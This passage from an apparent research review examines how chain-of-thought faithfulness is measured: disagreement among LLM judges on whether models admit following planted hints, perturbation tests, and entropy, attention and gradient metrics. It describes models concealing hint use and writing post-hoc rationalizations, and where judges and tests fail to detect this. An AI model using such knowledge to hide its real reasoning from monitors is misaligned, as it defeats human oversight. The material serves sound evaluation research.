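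That explanation works less well for the other hints. On grader hints, the classifiers disagreed on 543 of 2,829 traces, but the disagreements mostly cancelled out, leaving the overall rates within 3 points of each other. On metadata hints, the Sonnet judge was more generous. A stricter standard can't explain this, since reasoning cannot openly rely on a hint without referring to it somehow. Young gives the example of a model that picks the option "most consistent with the expected format". The Sonnet judge took this as an allusion to the metadata, which seems a generous reading. The panel also read at most 4,000 characters of a trace, while Sonnet read up to 8,000, taken from the beginning and end.

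### Findings that depend on the classifier

In *Lie to Me*, Young used the Sonnet judge for the main results and found that models acknowledged social pressure least often. Sycophancy hints had the second-lowest acknowledgment rate of the five hint types under that judge, but the highest under the pipeline.

Model rankings change too. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the pipeline, with 98.9%, and seventh under the Sonnet judge, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B goes from ninth to third. The rank correlation is 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings, but with only 12 models the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. *Lie to Me* described the rankings as stable across both classifiers, which was too optimistic.

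Even the most closely matched comparison of model sizes reverses when the judge changes. The Sonnet judge rates the larger of the two OLMo models 24 points more faithful than the smaller one, while the pipeline rates it 8 points less faithful.

### DeepSeek-R1 at 39%, 75% and 95%

Chen and colleagues reported that when DeepSeek-R1 used a hint, it acknowledged the hint 39% of the time. For the same model, Young's pipeline gives 94.8%, and Young's Sonnet judge gives 74.8% on the same traces. The 20-point difference between Young's figures therefore comes entirely from the choice of classifier. The gap between either figure and 39% has several other possible causes.

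Young used more explicit hints than Chen and colleagues, all of them wrong, and tested a version of R1 dated May 28, 2025, which came out after Chen and colleagues had published. Chen and colleagues also averaged over hint types, while Young pooled all the traces, which gives more weight to the hints that R1 followed most often. Giving each of Young's five text hints equal weight lowers the Sonnet figure from 74.8% to 66.6%. Young did not apply the correction for chance, and applying it would, if anything, widen the gap.

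The 2026 replication on thirty models is a cleaner test of the judge's role because it gave two judge models the same R1 transcripts and instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 rated R1 as far more faithful than Chen and colleagues had. Claude 3 Opus, a model from nearer the time of the original experiment, gave a score close to the published figure. The age of the judge may therefore explain much of the discrepancy.

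The choice of judge probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the replication's score and the published one. Chen and colleagues did not publish their exact judge prompt, so the researcher had to write one from their description. R1 also followed wrong hints far less often in the replication than in the original. The researcher could not explain why, and running R1 through a second hosting provider gave similar results. The two experiments were therefore judging different sets of answers that R1 had switched to match a hint, so the older judge's match with the published number could be partly a coincidence.

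One of the disputed transcripts concerns an 87-year-old patient of sound mind who refuses insulin. The hint, a piece of leaked grading code, indicated option B, asking a court to appoint a guardian. R1 argued at length for option C, letting her refuse, but kept returning to the code and at one point wrote "I'll go with that". It then answered B and gave new reasons for it. Opus 4.8 called this faithful. Claude 3 Opus called it unfaithful because, it said, R1 had reasoned its way to a final answer of C, even though its prompt stated that R1's final answer was B.

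Claude 3 Opus made a mistake here, and it would still be a mistake under a different definition of faithfulness. In the contract-law case from the previous section, where R1 applied the standard rule and noted that the metadata agreed, Claude 3 Opus accepted the trace and Opus 4.8 rejected it, so Claude 3 Opus is not simply the stricter judge. The researcher had no human labels, so the replication can't show which judge is right more often.

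### Is faithfulness an objective property of a model?

Young presents the results as evidence that faithfulness is not "an objective, measurable property of a model". This could mean that the concept is ill-defined, so there is no fact about how faithful a model is. It could also mean that researchers are measuring different things and calling them all faithfulness.

The evidence mostly supports the second reading, and Young also leans that way, calling faithfulness a family of related constructs. A judge can check objectively whether a trace mentions the professor. It is harder to settle whether the trace presents the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer, but that is also a question about what the text says. These are different questions, so scores of 97% for one and 54% for the other don't contradict each other.

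The standard definition of faithfulness concerns the model's computation, which neither question quite addresses. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, count a step as faithful only if the model's activations encode its content and that encoding helps cause the output. They distinguish this from monitorability, which depends on what a given monitor can detect in the trace. Young's classifiers read only the text, so by this definition none of them measures faithfulness. Their disagreement is therefore weak evidence about whether faithfulness itself is well defined.

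Judges seem to agree with humans more when the question is narrower, which suggests that the concept of faithfulness itself is not the problem. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) asked only whether a response mentioned a misleading cue, and its judge agreed with a human annotator with a kappa of 0.94 on 100 items.

The first reading is still partly right, because "relies on" has real borderline cases. In the average-speed example, the professor's opinion may have made the model accept a calculation that it would otherwise have rejected, and even the most careful reading would not settle whether the written check was sincere. Researchers could agree on a rule for such cases, but it would be partly a convention.

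Young also argues that the gap between classifiers is not measurement error. That claim is too strong, given the insulin case and the prompt shared by the panel and the Sonnet judge. Without human labels, the study cannot show how much of the gap comes from different definitions and how much comes from mistakes in applying them.

Young recommends that researchers publish their judge prompts, run at least two classifiers and report the range of results. The first two are good ideas and needn't cost much, since running Sonnet on all 10,276 traces cost $48.99. A range is less helpful, because readers would take "69.7% to 82.6%" as uncertainty about one quantity, when much of the spread comes from combining two, mention and reliance. Reporting them separately would be better.

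Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, use another standard. They gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, and counted a trace as faithful only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. A trace that mentions the preference once and then simply argues for it would pass a test that only requires a mention, but it would fail this one.

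Two judges from different companies scored every transcript with the same rubric. Their agreement was 0.75 on AC1, a statistic like kappa that is more stable when one label dominates. The second judge scored every model higher and changed some of the rankings, although the rank correlation was 0.85. The main findings held under both judges, including that models state such decisions more often when the preference is in the user's message than when it arrives through a tool. This suggests that comparisons within a study can hold under a different judge with the same rubric, even if the percentages change.

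### Testing the judges on planted errors

Comparing judges with each other cannot show whether they read reasoning well. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, tested how well judges read reasoning by inserting errors at known places in sound solutions. They took 450 solutions to competition math problems in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model then replaced one step from the middle of each solution with a plausible but illogical version, for example by changing "add 19*x*" to "subtract 19*x*". They tested three judges from 2025: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini.

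When judges saw the altered step and everything before it, DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors, 94.7%, but it also rejected 29.6% of the original, correct steps. The model o4-mini caught 92.0% of the errors and wrongly rejected only 10.4% of the correct steps, which makes it the better judge. Detection rates alone would have favored DeepSeek-V3.1.

The judges did much worse when they had to check an entire solution. They reported an error in 88% to 94% of the damaged solutions but identified the right step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the undamaged solutions, so many of their apparent successes may have been luck.

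In a separate test, Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of each solution's middle steps and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of those steps gone, the average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3, compared with a reference score of 2.2. The reference scores are not fully independent, because GPT-4.1, which was also one of the judges, produced them with access to the complete solution. Even so, a rating of about 3 seems too high for a solution missing most of its middle steps.

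These tests measure whether a judge can spot illogical and missing steps. Mittal and Arike describe them as tests of faithfulness, but an argument can be sound without being faithful. The tests also don't directly measure whether a judge can recognize an admitted hint. However, the altered steps that o4-mini missed contained far fewer mathematical symbols than those it caught, so it seems to have had more trouble with errors in ordinary prose. This weakness probably matters for hint tests, because a model would normally use prose to admit to following a professor.

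## Editing the reasoning, and what the results say about model size

In a perturbation test, the experimenter edits or removes part of a model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. These tests need neither a planted hint nor a judge, and a simple program can check the answer if it is short. They measure what Jia and colleagues call necessity, which is whether the model uses its reasoning.

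Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced the standard set of tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They ran the tests on a 175-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained as an assistant, using eight multiple-choice tasks and sampling 100 traces per question. The traces were short by current standards, averaging four sentences.

### Four tests and what each rules out

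Each test looks for one way in which reasoning could be unfaithful:

- Early answering looks for post-hoc reasoning. The experimenter cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and asks for an answer. If the model gives its final answer after one sentence, it had probably settled on it before writing the rest.
- Adding mistakes also looks for post-hoc reasoning. Another model rewrites one sentence so that it contains an error, and the tested model continues from there. If it still reaches the original answer, it may be ignoring what it wrote.
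- Filler text checks whether the model benefits only from extra computation. A model does some computation for every token, so it could in principle work on a problem while writing something irrelevant. The experimenter replaces the reasoning with rows of dots and measures accuracy.
- Paraphrasing checks whether the wording carries hidden information. Another model rewords the start of the reasoning without seeing the question, and the tested model continues from there. If a code in the original wording had helped, accuracy should fall.

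The dots did not improve accuracy on any task, and paraphrasing barely changed it. These results are decent evidence against hidden computation and hidden codes in this model, though a model trained differently could show either.

The other two tests gave more varied results. In one example, the model had to work out what share of a population owned at least four TVs, given that 30% owned a TV and 24% of those owned at least four. It correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as choosing the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. If the model had chosen the closest option, it would have returned to its original answer, and the test would have recorded that the mistake had no effect.

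Each score in the table below is the area over a curve. The curve shows how often the model gives its original answer as it receives more of the reasoning, or as the mistake comes later. A score of 0 means the edits never changed the answer, and higher scores mean the model depended more on its reasoning.

| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
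|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
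| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Lanham and colleagues were surprised that the scores had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, which has the second-highest scores, reasoning improved accuracy by only 1 point. The scores are much more closely related to accuracy *without* reasoning. They are highest on the two tasks where the model did worst without it, and lowest on the three where it did best. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model may rely more on its reasoning when it can't do the task without it.

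### The step-removal score

A common variant deletes one step at a time and keeps the rest. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, give the formula that *FaithCoT-Bench* uses. For a trace with *T* steps and answer *a*, the score is

(1/*T*) × Σᵢ | P(*a* | all steps) − P(*a* | all steps except step *i*) |,

where P is the probability that the model gives to *a*. This is the average change in the answer's probability when a step is deleted. A higher score is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning.

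For the triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, the model might give the answer 30 cm a probability of 0.98 after its full reasoning. This probability and the others here are invented.

| Deleted step | Probability of "30 cm" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The perimeter includes the third side, so we need its length. | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 2. The third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm. | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 3. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. | 0.80 | 0.18 |

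The score is (0.01 + 0.03 + 0.18) / 3, or about 0.07. Step 2 contains the only real calculation of the third side, but deleting it has little effect because step 3 repeats the 13.

Cutting off the end of a trace avoids this problem. *LIFT* (2025) formalizes early answering by scoring step *i* as the drop in the answer's log-probability when that step and all later ones are removed. If the model gives 30 cm a probability of 0.60 after reading only step 1, the score for step 2 is ln(0.98) − ln(0.60), or 0.49. This score measures the combined effect of steps 2 and 3, so it doesn't show how much step 2 contributed by itself.

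Step-removal scores are also hard to compare between traces of different lengths. Suppose deleting one step lowers the answer's probability from 1 to 0, and deleting any other step doesn't change it. A three-step trace then scores 0.33 and a 200-step trace scores 0.005, even though both answers depend completely on one step.

### When an answer does not depend on the reasoning

All these scores treat dependence as evidence of faithfulness. *FaithCoT-Bench* justifies this on the grounds that faithful reasoning should have a causal link to the answer. Lanham and colleagues argue that if reasoning doesn't change the answer, there is "no strong reason to believe" that it is faithful. This is a weaker claim than calling the reasoning unfaithful, and they say explicitly that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. People who use the scores often omit this qualification.

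The qualification matters whenever a model can solve a question without writing anything. Suppose a model can work out the triangle's perimeter internally by finding the third side and adding, and writes those same steps when asked to show its reasoning. Deleting them doesn't change its answer, because the model can do the calculation again, so the trace scores close to 0. A model that had memorized the answer and invented the derivation would get the same score, so the test can't distinguish the two models, even though the first one's trace is accurate.

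A model can also get a low score by reasoning well. In the test that adds mistakes, a careful model might notice the error, correct it and reach its original answer. The test would count the unchanged answer as a sign that the model hadn't read its reasoning closely, even though it had. The added text may also not contain an error, since Lanham and colleagues judged that their method produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, not every time.

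The same problem affects early answering on newer reasoning models. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the answer's probability after each step and found that it often jumps to a stable, high level in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance. They call the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning the steps have no effect on the answer. Some of those steps are probably padding, but others may be checks. When a model checks its work and finds no error, the answer stays the same, even if finding an error would have changed it.

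High scores can also mislead. A model that works backwards from a hint may write a false derivation and then depend on it, because it couldn't reach that answer any other way. Angdembay and colleagues suggest this is one reason step-removal scores ran opposite to human labels on *FaithCoT-Bench*. A model that really solved the problem can work out the answer again after a step is deleted, while a model that wrote a rationalization may not be able to.

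*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) put the lines of finished reasoning traces in random order and found that accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Deleting every letter from mathematical reasoning, which leaves mainly numbers and symbols, lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points. In both cases, the models were probably picking the answer out of what remained rather than following the argument. Lanham and colleagues had anticipated this in their paraphrasing test, where they reworded only the beginning of the reasoning because the last steps almost always state the answer.

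### Two hundred thousand reruns

Deleting each step in turn takes one rerun per step. For 1,000 questions with four-step traces, like those of Lanham and colleagues, that is 4,000 reruns. Reasoning models can easily write 200 steps per question, which would raise the total to 200,000.

Each rerun also takes more compute as traces get longer. If a step is about 20 tokens, the model processes roughly 4,000 tokens of reasoning per rerun, or 800 million in total. Doubling the length of the traces doubles both the number of reruns and the length of each one, so the total number of tokens quadruples. Early answering can avoid some of this processing because every shortened trace is the beginning of the same full trace, so the model can process that trace once and save the intermediate results. After a deletion, it has to reprocess everything that follows the missing step. Gradients can estimate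 the effects of all the steps at once, but only with white-box access.

Adding mistakes takes even more compute, since the model has to write the rest of its reasoning again. A mistake at a random point in a 200-step trace leaves about 100 steps to write, so 200,000 reruns produce about 20 million new steps, a hundred times as many as the original traces contained.

These figures assume one rerun for each edit, but answers vary between runs. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) samples five completions to measure whether a set of steps is necessary or sufficient. Sampling five completions for every deletion would bring the total to a million.

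When Lanham and colleagues studied model size, they avoided most of this computation by comparing each model's answers with and without any reasoning, instead of editing the reasoning. This comparison takes one extra answer per question, however long the trace is, and it ranked the tasks in much the same order as the full tests. The well-known result about model size comes from this comparison, not from early answering or added mistakes.

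### The peak at 13 billion parameters

Lanham and colleagues applied the shortcut to a family of models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On six of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer when it could reason more often than smaller or larger models did. They concluded that "only models of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to reason faithfully on a given task, and that people who need faithful reasoning might do better with a smaller model.

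Lanham and colleagues also tested the models on addition problems, where they could control the difficulty. Larger models changed their answers less often, and so did models of the same size on easier problems. The rate didn't peak at mid-sized models here, but the researchers left out the two smallest models because they didn't reliably give a whole number as an answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the experiment with three families of open models. Its unfaithfulness score is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. If the peak at 13 billion parameters held for language models in general, it should have appeared at roughly the same size in other families.

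It did not. In the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the most faithful model by this measure had about 1 billion. For Llama 2, which has 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter models, Bentham and colleagues concluded that the turning point must lie below 7 billion, because unfaithfulness generally rose with size. But when the options stayed in the same order, the 70-billion model had the highest unfaithfulness score of the three on six tasks and the lowest on AQuA and MMLU, the two tasks where reasoning improved its accuracy most. The FLAN-T5 models showed no clear trend by themselves.

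Difficulty didn't move the turning point in the expected way either. On both two-digit and three-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model changed its answers most. With only three sizes to compare, this result gives little evidence of where the real turning point is.

### Letter preferences and accuracy

The smallest models looked unfaithful because they chose answers by letter rather than by content. On ARC Easy, the smallest Pythia model almost always chose the same letter. It gave the same answer with and without reasoning 99.4% of the time, but only about a quarter of its answers were correct, which is what guessing would produce. When Bentham and colleagues put the options in a different order for the two conditions, the model's unfaithfulness score fell from 99.4% to 25.0%. The score for the largest Llama 2 model, which was responding to the content of the options, fell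 only from 91.1% to 89.2%.

This could explain why the smaller models in Anthropic's family seemed less faithful than the 13-billion-parameter model. Bentham and colleagues couldn't check, because those models are not public and Lanham and colleagues had not reported how they ordered the options. The results on addition problems fit this explanation, since those problems have no letters to choose from and the results showed no peak.

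Bentham and colleagues also published a normalized score meant to correct for letter preferences. They divide the unfaithfulness score by *N*, the share of questions on which a model answering without reasoning picks the same letter after the options have moved. According to the paper, this greatly lowers the scores of small models.

The printed formula can't do that, because *N* is a share and never exceeds 1, so dividing by it can only raise a score or leave it unchanged. For a model that always picks the same letter, *N* is 1 and a score of 99% stays at 99%. With four options, a model that always follows the content would pick the same letter about a quarter of the time, so a score of 91% would become 364%. The definition in Bentham and colleagues' conference slides has the same problem. The README of the public code, utahnlp's *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, lists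 three ways of ordering the options but no normalization step. Either the published scores come from some other calculation or the formula contains an error.

This matters because the paper's best-known numbers use the normalized score. Before normalization, accuracy explained almost none of the variation in unfaithfulness, with an R² of 0.025, where 1 would mean that all points lie on a straight line. After normalization, R² was 0.74. The conclusion doesn't depend on the formula, though. The experiment with reordered options gave an R² of 0.86 in the same paper, and 0.91 in the first version of the study by Bentham and colleagues, which relied on reordering without normalization. They preferred the normalized score because reordering changes both the order of the options and the presence of reasoning.

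Arithmetic makes a strong relationship almost inevitable. A model that answers a question correctly both with and without reasoning has given the same answer twice, so its answer can change only on questions it gets wrong at least once. A model that is right 95% of the time in both conditions can therefore change its answer on at most 10% of questions, and one that is always right must score as completely unfaithful. With the options in the same order, the largest Llama 2 model was right on 93% of ARC Easy questions without reasoning and 91% with it. It could have changed its answer on at most 16% of them, and it did so on 9%.

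So the peak at 13 billion parameters could have appeared without any difference in how faithfully the models described their reasoning. Letter preferences may have lowered the scores of the small models, and accuracy limited the scores of the large ones. Larger models may still be less faithful, but this measure is poor evidence for it. In their slides, Bentham and colleagues ask whether larger models' reasoning is less faithful or whether current methods are unable to find evidence that it is faithful.

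### Removing steps in 16 frontier models

The step-removal score needs answer probabilities, which many providers of closed models don't release. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) avoids needing them by checking only whether the answer changes. It tests 16 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on up to six tasks.

They split a model's response into sentences and rerun the model in two ways. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that lead to the original answer when the model sees only that sentence and the question. (Jia and colleagues use "sufficient" for the reasoning as a whole, so the two meanings are different.) The combined score is

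necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

If removing two of six sentences changes the answer, and one sentence is enough by itself, the score is 2/6 × 5/6, or 0.28. The triangle trace above would score 0, because 30 cm remained the most likely answer after every deletion.

A trace with *n* sentences takes 2*n* + 3 reruns, including three with the sentences in random order. A typical six-sentence response takes 15 reruns, and Basu and Chakraborty put the cost at $1 to $2 per model and task. A 200-sentence trace would need 403 reruns.

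| Model | Sentiment: necessity | Sentiment: sufficiency | Math: necessity | Math: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| Grok-4, non-reasoning | 7.2% | 89.7% | 6.5% | 40.1% |
| Grok-4, reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
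| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| Six small models (average) | 8% | 76% | 55% | 14% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most frontier models write "decorative" reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, not size, makes the difference. They point out that MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B both use 10 billion parameters per token, but their necessity scores on movie-review sentiment are 37% and 0%, respectively.

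The o4-mini result, which is central to this conclusion, looks wrong. The sentiment task has two possible answers, and the sufficiency prompt includes the whole review. Random guessing would match the model's original answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched it 1.6% of the time. Either o4-mini nearly always reversed its verdict, or the program often failed to find an answer in its output and counted that as a change. The second explanation seems much more likely, and it would inflate necessity too. Basu and Chakraborty found an error of this kind on a news-classification task in the same study. When they corrected the program that reads answers, Claude Opus's necessity on that task fell from 73% to 3.5%.

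Some of the accuracy figures have the same problem. Kimi-K2.5 scored 0% on the sentiment task when told to answer directly, in three different prompt formats. Basu and Chakraborty take this to mean that it can't do the task without reasoning, but random guessing would score about 50%.

The case for reinforcement learning is also weak for other reasons. The two DeepSeek-R1 models in the study are distilled versions, which DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's outputs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. xAI has not said how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, and Basu and Chakraborty classified it as lacking this training because of how it behaved, which makes the argument partly circular. They also cite Han and colleagues, who found that standard reinforcement learning with checkable rewards reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

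### Whether the newer test escapes accuracy

Basu and Chakraborty sorted 22 combinations of model and task by whether reasoning raised accuracy by more than 20 points and whether necessity was above 20%. Both were true in seven cases, and neither was true in nine. In the other six, reasoning helped but individual steps didn't matter, a pattern they call scaffolding. They found no cases in which steps mattered but reasoning didn't help much, and they see this as support for their framework.

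We would also expect this if the test can't detect faithful reasoning on questions that a model can answer without reasoning. The prompts always include the original question. If GPT-5.4 can tell that a review is negative just by reading it, it will answer "negative" no matter which sentence of its explanation is removed, and even when only one sentence is left. Its scores of 0.1% and 98.2% show that the task is easy for it, but they are little evidence of whether its explanation is accurate.

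Several other results in the study fit this account. Excluding o4-mini, Basu and Chakraborty list 17 results on the four tasks other than sentiment and math. The eight results with accuracy above 81% all have necessity below 7%, while the other nine have necessity of at least 39%. All eight accurate results come from Claude Opus and DeepSeek-V3.2, so other differences between models could explain part of the gap. But the pattern also appears within DeepSeek-V3.2. When a different prompt raised its necessity on sentiment from 11.9% to 20.6%, its accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. The small models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, also had far higher necessity on math than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus, which resembles the earlier finding that larger models are less faithful.

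Accuracy does not fully explain necessity. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 92% of the math problems right with a necessity of 54%. If their accuracy figures are right, the scaffolding cases show that a model can depend on reasoning without depending on any particular sentence of it. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 55 points on math from reasoning, but its necessity was only 4%. A plausible explanation is that its traces repeat information, as the triangle trace repeats the 13.

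Redundancy can explain very low necessity scores, though Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation. If a model has two independent routes to an answer, each sufficient by itself, necessity can be zero, because when a deletion blocks one route, the model can still use the other. Basu and Chakraborty argue that if there are *k* such routes, removing a step can affect at most one of them, so necessity is at most 1/*k*. From GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1%, they infer that it would need at least 1,000 routes, which they consider absurd. But their inequality gives 1,000 as the maximum number of routes.

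An experimenter could avoid much of the problem by using only tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that such tasks exist for Transformers. On tasks it calls maximally serial, no Transformer, however it is trained, can keep its accuracy if the experimenter replaces the reasoning with text that doesn't depend on the reasoning's content. For these tasks, the assumption that a successful model depends on its reasoning is correct.

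But if every successful model must depend on its reasoning, passing the test doesn't show which models are more faithful. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is complete. Most questions people ask models are not of this kind. On an ordinary medical or legal question, a strong model may have computed the answer before it writes anything.

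## Tracing information from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer

Jia and colleagues vary what the model can see while it writes the answer, instead of editing the reasoning as perturbation tests do. They compare the model's answer when it sees both the prompt and the reasoning with its answers when it sees only one of them. The method needs no planted hints or task-specific edits, so in principle it works on any trace that divides into a prompt (P), a chain of thought (C) and an answer (A).

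### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity as formulas

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty. If the possible answers have probabilities p(*a*), then H = −Σ p(*a*) ln p(*a*), in units called nats. It is 0 when one answer is certain and ln 2, or about 0.69, when two answers are equally likely. H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the reasoning. Conditional mutual information, I(P; A | C), is how much of that remaining uncertainty the prompt would remove:

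I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C).

Jia and colleagues use these quantities to define two of their three properties:

- Reasoning is sufficient if H(A | C) is low.
- It is complete if I(P; A | C) is close to 0.
- It is necessary if A depends causally on C, which has no entropy formula.

Entropy can't be negative, so I(P; A | C) can't be larger than H(A | C). When the reasoning settles the answer, both are zero, and the reasoning counts as complete no matter what it leaves out. Even the trigonometry derivation that a model worked backwards from a hint would count as complete.

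The formula does catch the failure that Jia and colleagues use as their main illustration, in which a hint changes the answer while the reasoning stays nearly the same and doesn't account for the change. But models also invent justifications for hinted answers, as Chen and colleagues found when they rewarded a model for following hints. A measure built on this definition would miss many of those cases.

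### Entropy, masks and gradients

To score sufficiency, Jia and colleagues give the reasoning to a separate reference model, *q*, and compute the entropy of its predicted answer, H_q(A | C). Using a separate model avoids relying on the tested model to assess its own reasoning. However, the entropy measures how certain *q*'s prediction is, not whether it matches the tested model's answer. If the reasoning clearly supports one option but the tested model chooses another because of a hint, *q* will predict the first option with low entropy, and the reasoning will score as sufficient. Measuring the probability that *q* assigns to the tested model's answer would avoid this.

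The second family of metrics uses attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer draws on earlier tokens to generate a new one. An attention mask sets chosen connections to zero. If the mask blocks the answer tokens from attending to the prompt, the model's answer probabilities are p(A | C). Blocking attention to the reasoning instead gives p(A | P), and using no mask gives p(A | P, C).

Jia and colleagues compare these distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

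D(p ‖ r) = Σ p(*a*) ln [p(*a*) / r(*a*)],

which is 0 when the two distributions p and r are identical and has no upper limit. Their two scores are

KL-DE = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) ) and KL-Nec = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) ).

DE stands for direct effect. A high KL-DE means the answer changes when the model can't use the prompt directly, which is evidence that the reasoning was incomplete. A high KL-Nec means the answer changes when the model can't use the reasoning, which is evidence that the reasoning was necessary.

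Both comparisons have precedents in work on highlighted passages as explanations, but under different names. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes a "sufficiency" score that compares the full text with the highlighted passage alone. This score is closer to KL-DE, the completeness score here.

For a question with two options, the probabilities might be:

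| What the answer can draw on | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reasoning | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Reasoning only | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Prompt only | 0.85 | 0.15 |

KL-DE = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.23 nats.

KL-Nec = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.85) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.15) = 0.051 − 0.041, or about 0.01 nats.

From the reasoning alone, the model only slightly prefers A, so most of its confidence seems to come straight from the prompt. Removing the reasoning hardly changes the model's prediction, so KL-Nec is low. On Jia and colleagues' account, the model is taking a shortcut from prompt to answer. But a low KL-Nec has the same weakness as a low step-removal score, because honest reasoning about a question the model can solve internally would also score low.

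The third family uses gradients. Let L_A be the answer loss, which is the negative log-probability of the answer the model gave, and let **e**_*t* be the embedding of token *t*, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. Then

*g*_*t* = ‖ ∂L_A / ∂**e**_*t* ‖

is the size of the gradient, or how strongly a tiny change to that token would affect the loss. Grad-DE is the sum of *g*_*t* over the prompt tokens, divided by the sum over all tokens in the prompt, reasoning and answer. Grad-Nec is the same share for the reasoning tokens. If the sums are 30 for the prompt, 60 for the reasoning and 10 for the answer, Grad-DE is 0.30 and Grad-Nec is 0.60. Lower Grad-DE and higher Grad-Nec are supposed to indicate more faithful reasoning.

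These scores take little compute. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) uses a closely related gradient score to decide which tokens to reinforce in training, and it takes one forward and one backward pass per trace. For 1,000 questions with 200-step traces, that would be 1,000 passes in each direction, while deleting every step in turn would take 200,000 reruns. The KL scores need three forward passes per trace.

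### One comparison between two models

To check the metrics, Jia and colleagues gave hinted GPQA questions to Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B and kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Four language models judged whether the reasoning explicitly acknowledged the hint's influence, and found that it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for the DeepSeek model. Jia and colleagues then tested whether the metrics, which didn't use those judgments, would also rank Qwen3-8B as more faithful.

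The entropy and gradient metrics separated the models in the right order. Qwen3-8B had lower H_q(A | C), lower Grad-DE and higher Grad-Nec, all by statistically significant margins. KL-Nec also separated the models significantly, but in the wrong order, because blocking the reasoning changed the more open model's answers less.

Jia and colleagues say only that KL-Nec has some bias. One plausible cause is that every prompt in this sample contained a hint that the model would follow. With the reasoning blocked, the model could still copy the hinted answer from the prompt, so KL-Nec would be low whether or not the reasoning had mentioned using the hint. Qwen3-8B may simply have copied hints more readily.

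This is weak evidence for a general measure. With only two models to rank, a metric unrelated to faithfulness would get the order right half the time. The three successes also aren't independent, because Grad-DE and Grad-Nec add up to 1 minus the answer tokens' share, so when one falls the other will usually rise. The significance tests show that the two models differ on each metric, but size, developer or writing style, among other things, could explain the differences. A harder test would be to use the metrics to separate acknowledged hints from unacknowledged ones within a single model.

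The metrics are also judged against a hint test scored by language models, which has its own problems. Zaman and Srivastava would dispute that the DeepSeek model is unfaithful in the cases where it doesn't mention the hint. If the metrics are validated by their agreement with hint mentions, it is hard to know how to interpret them on tasks without hints, where a general measure would be most useful.

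### When the answer is nearly certain

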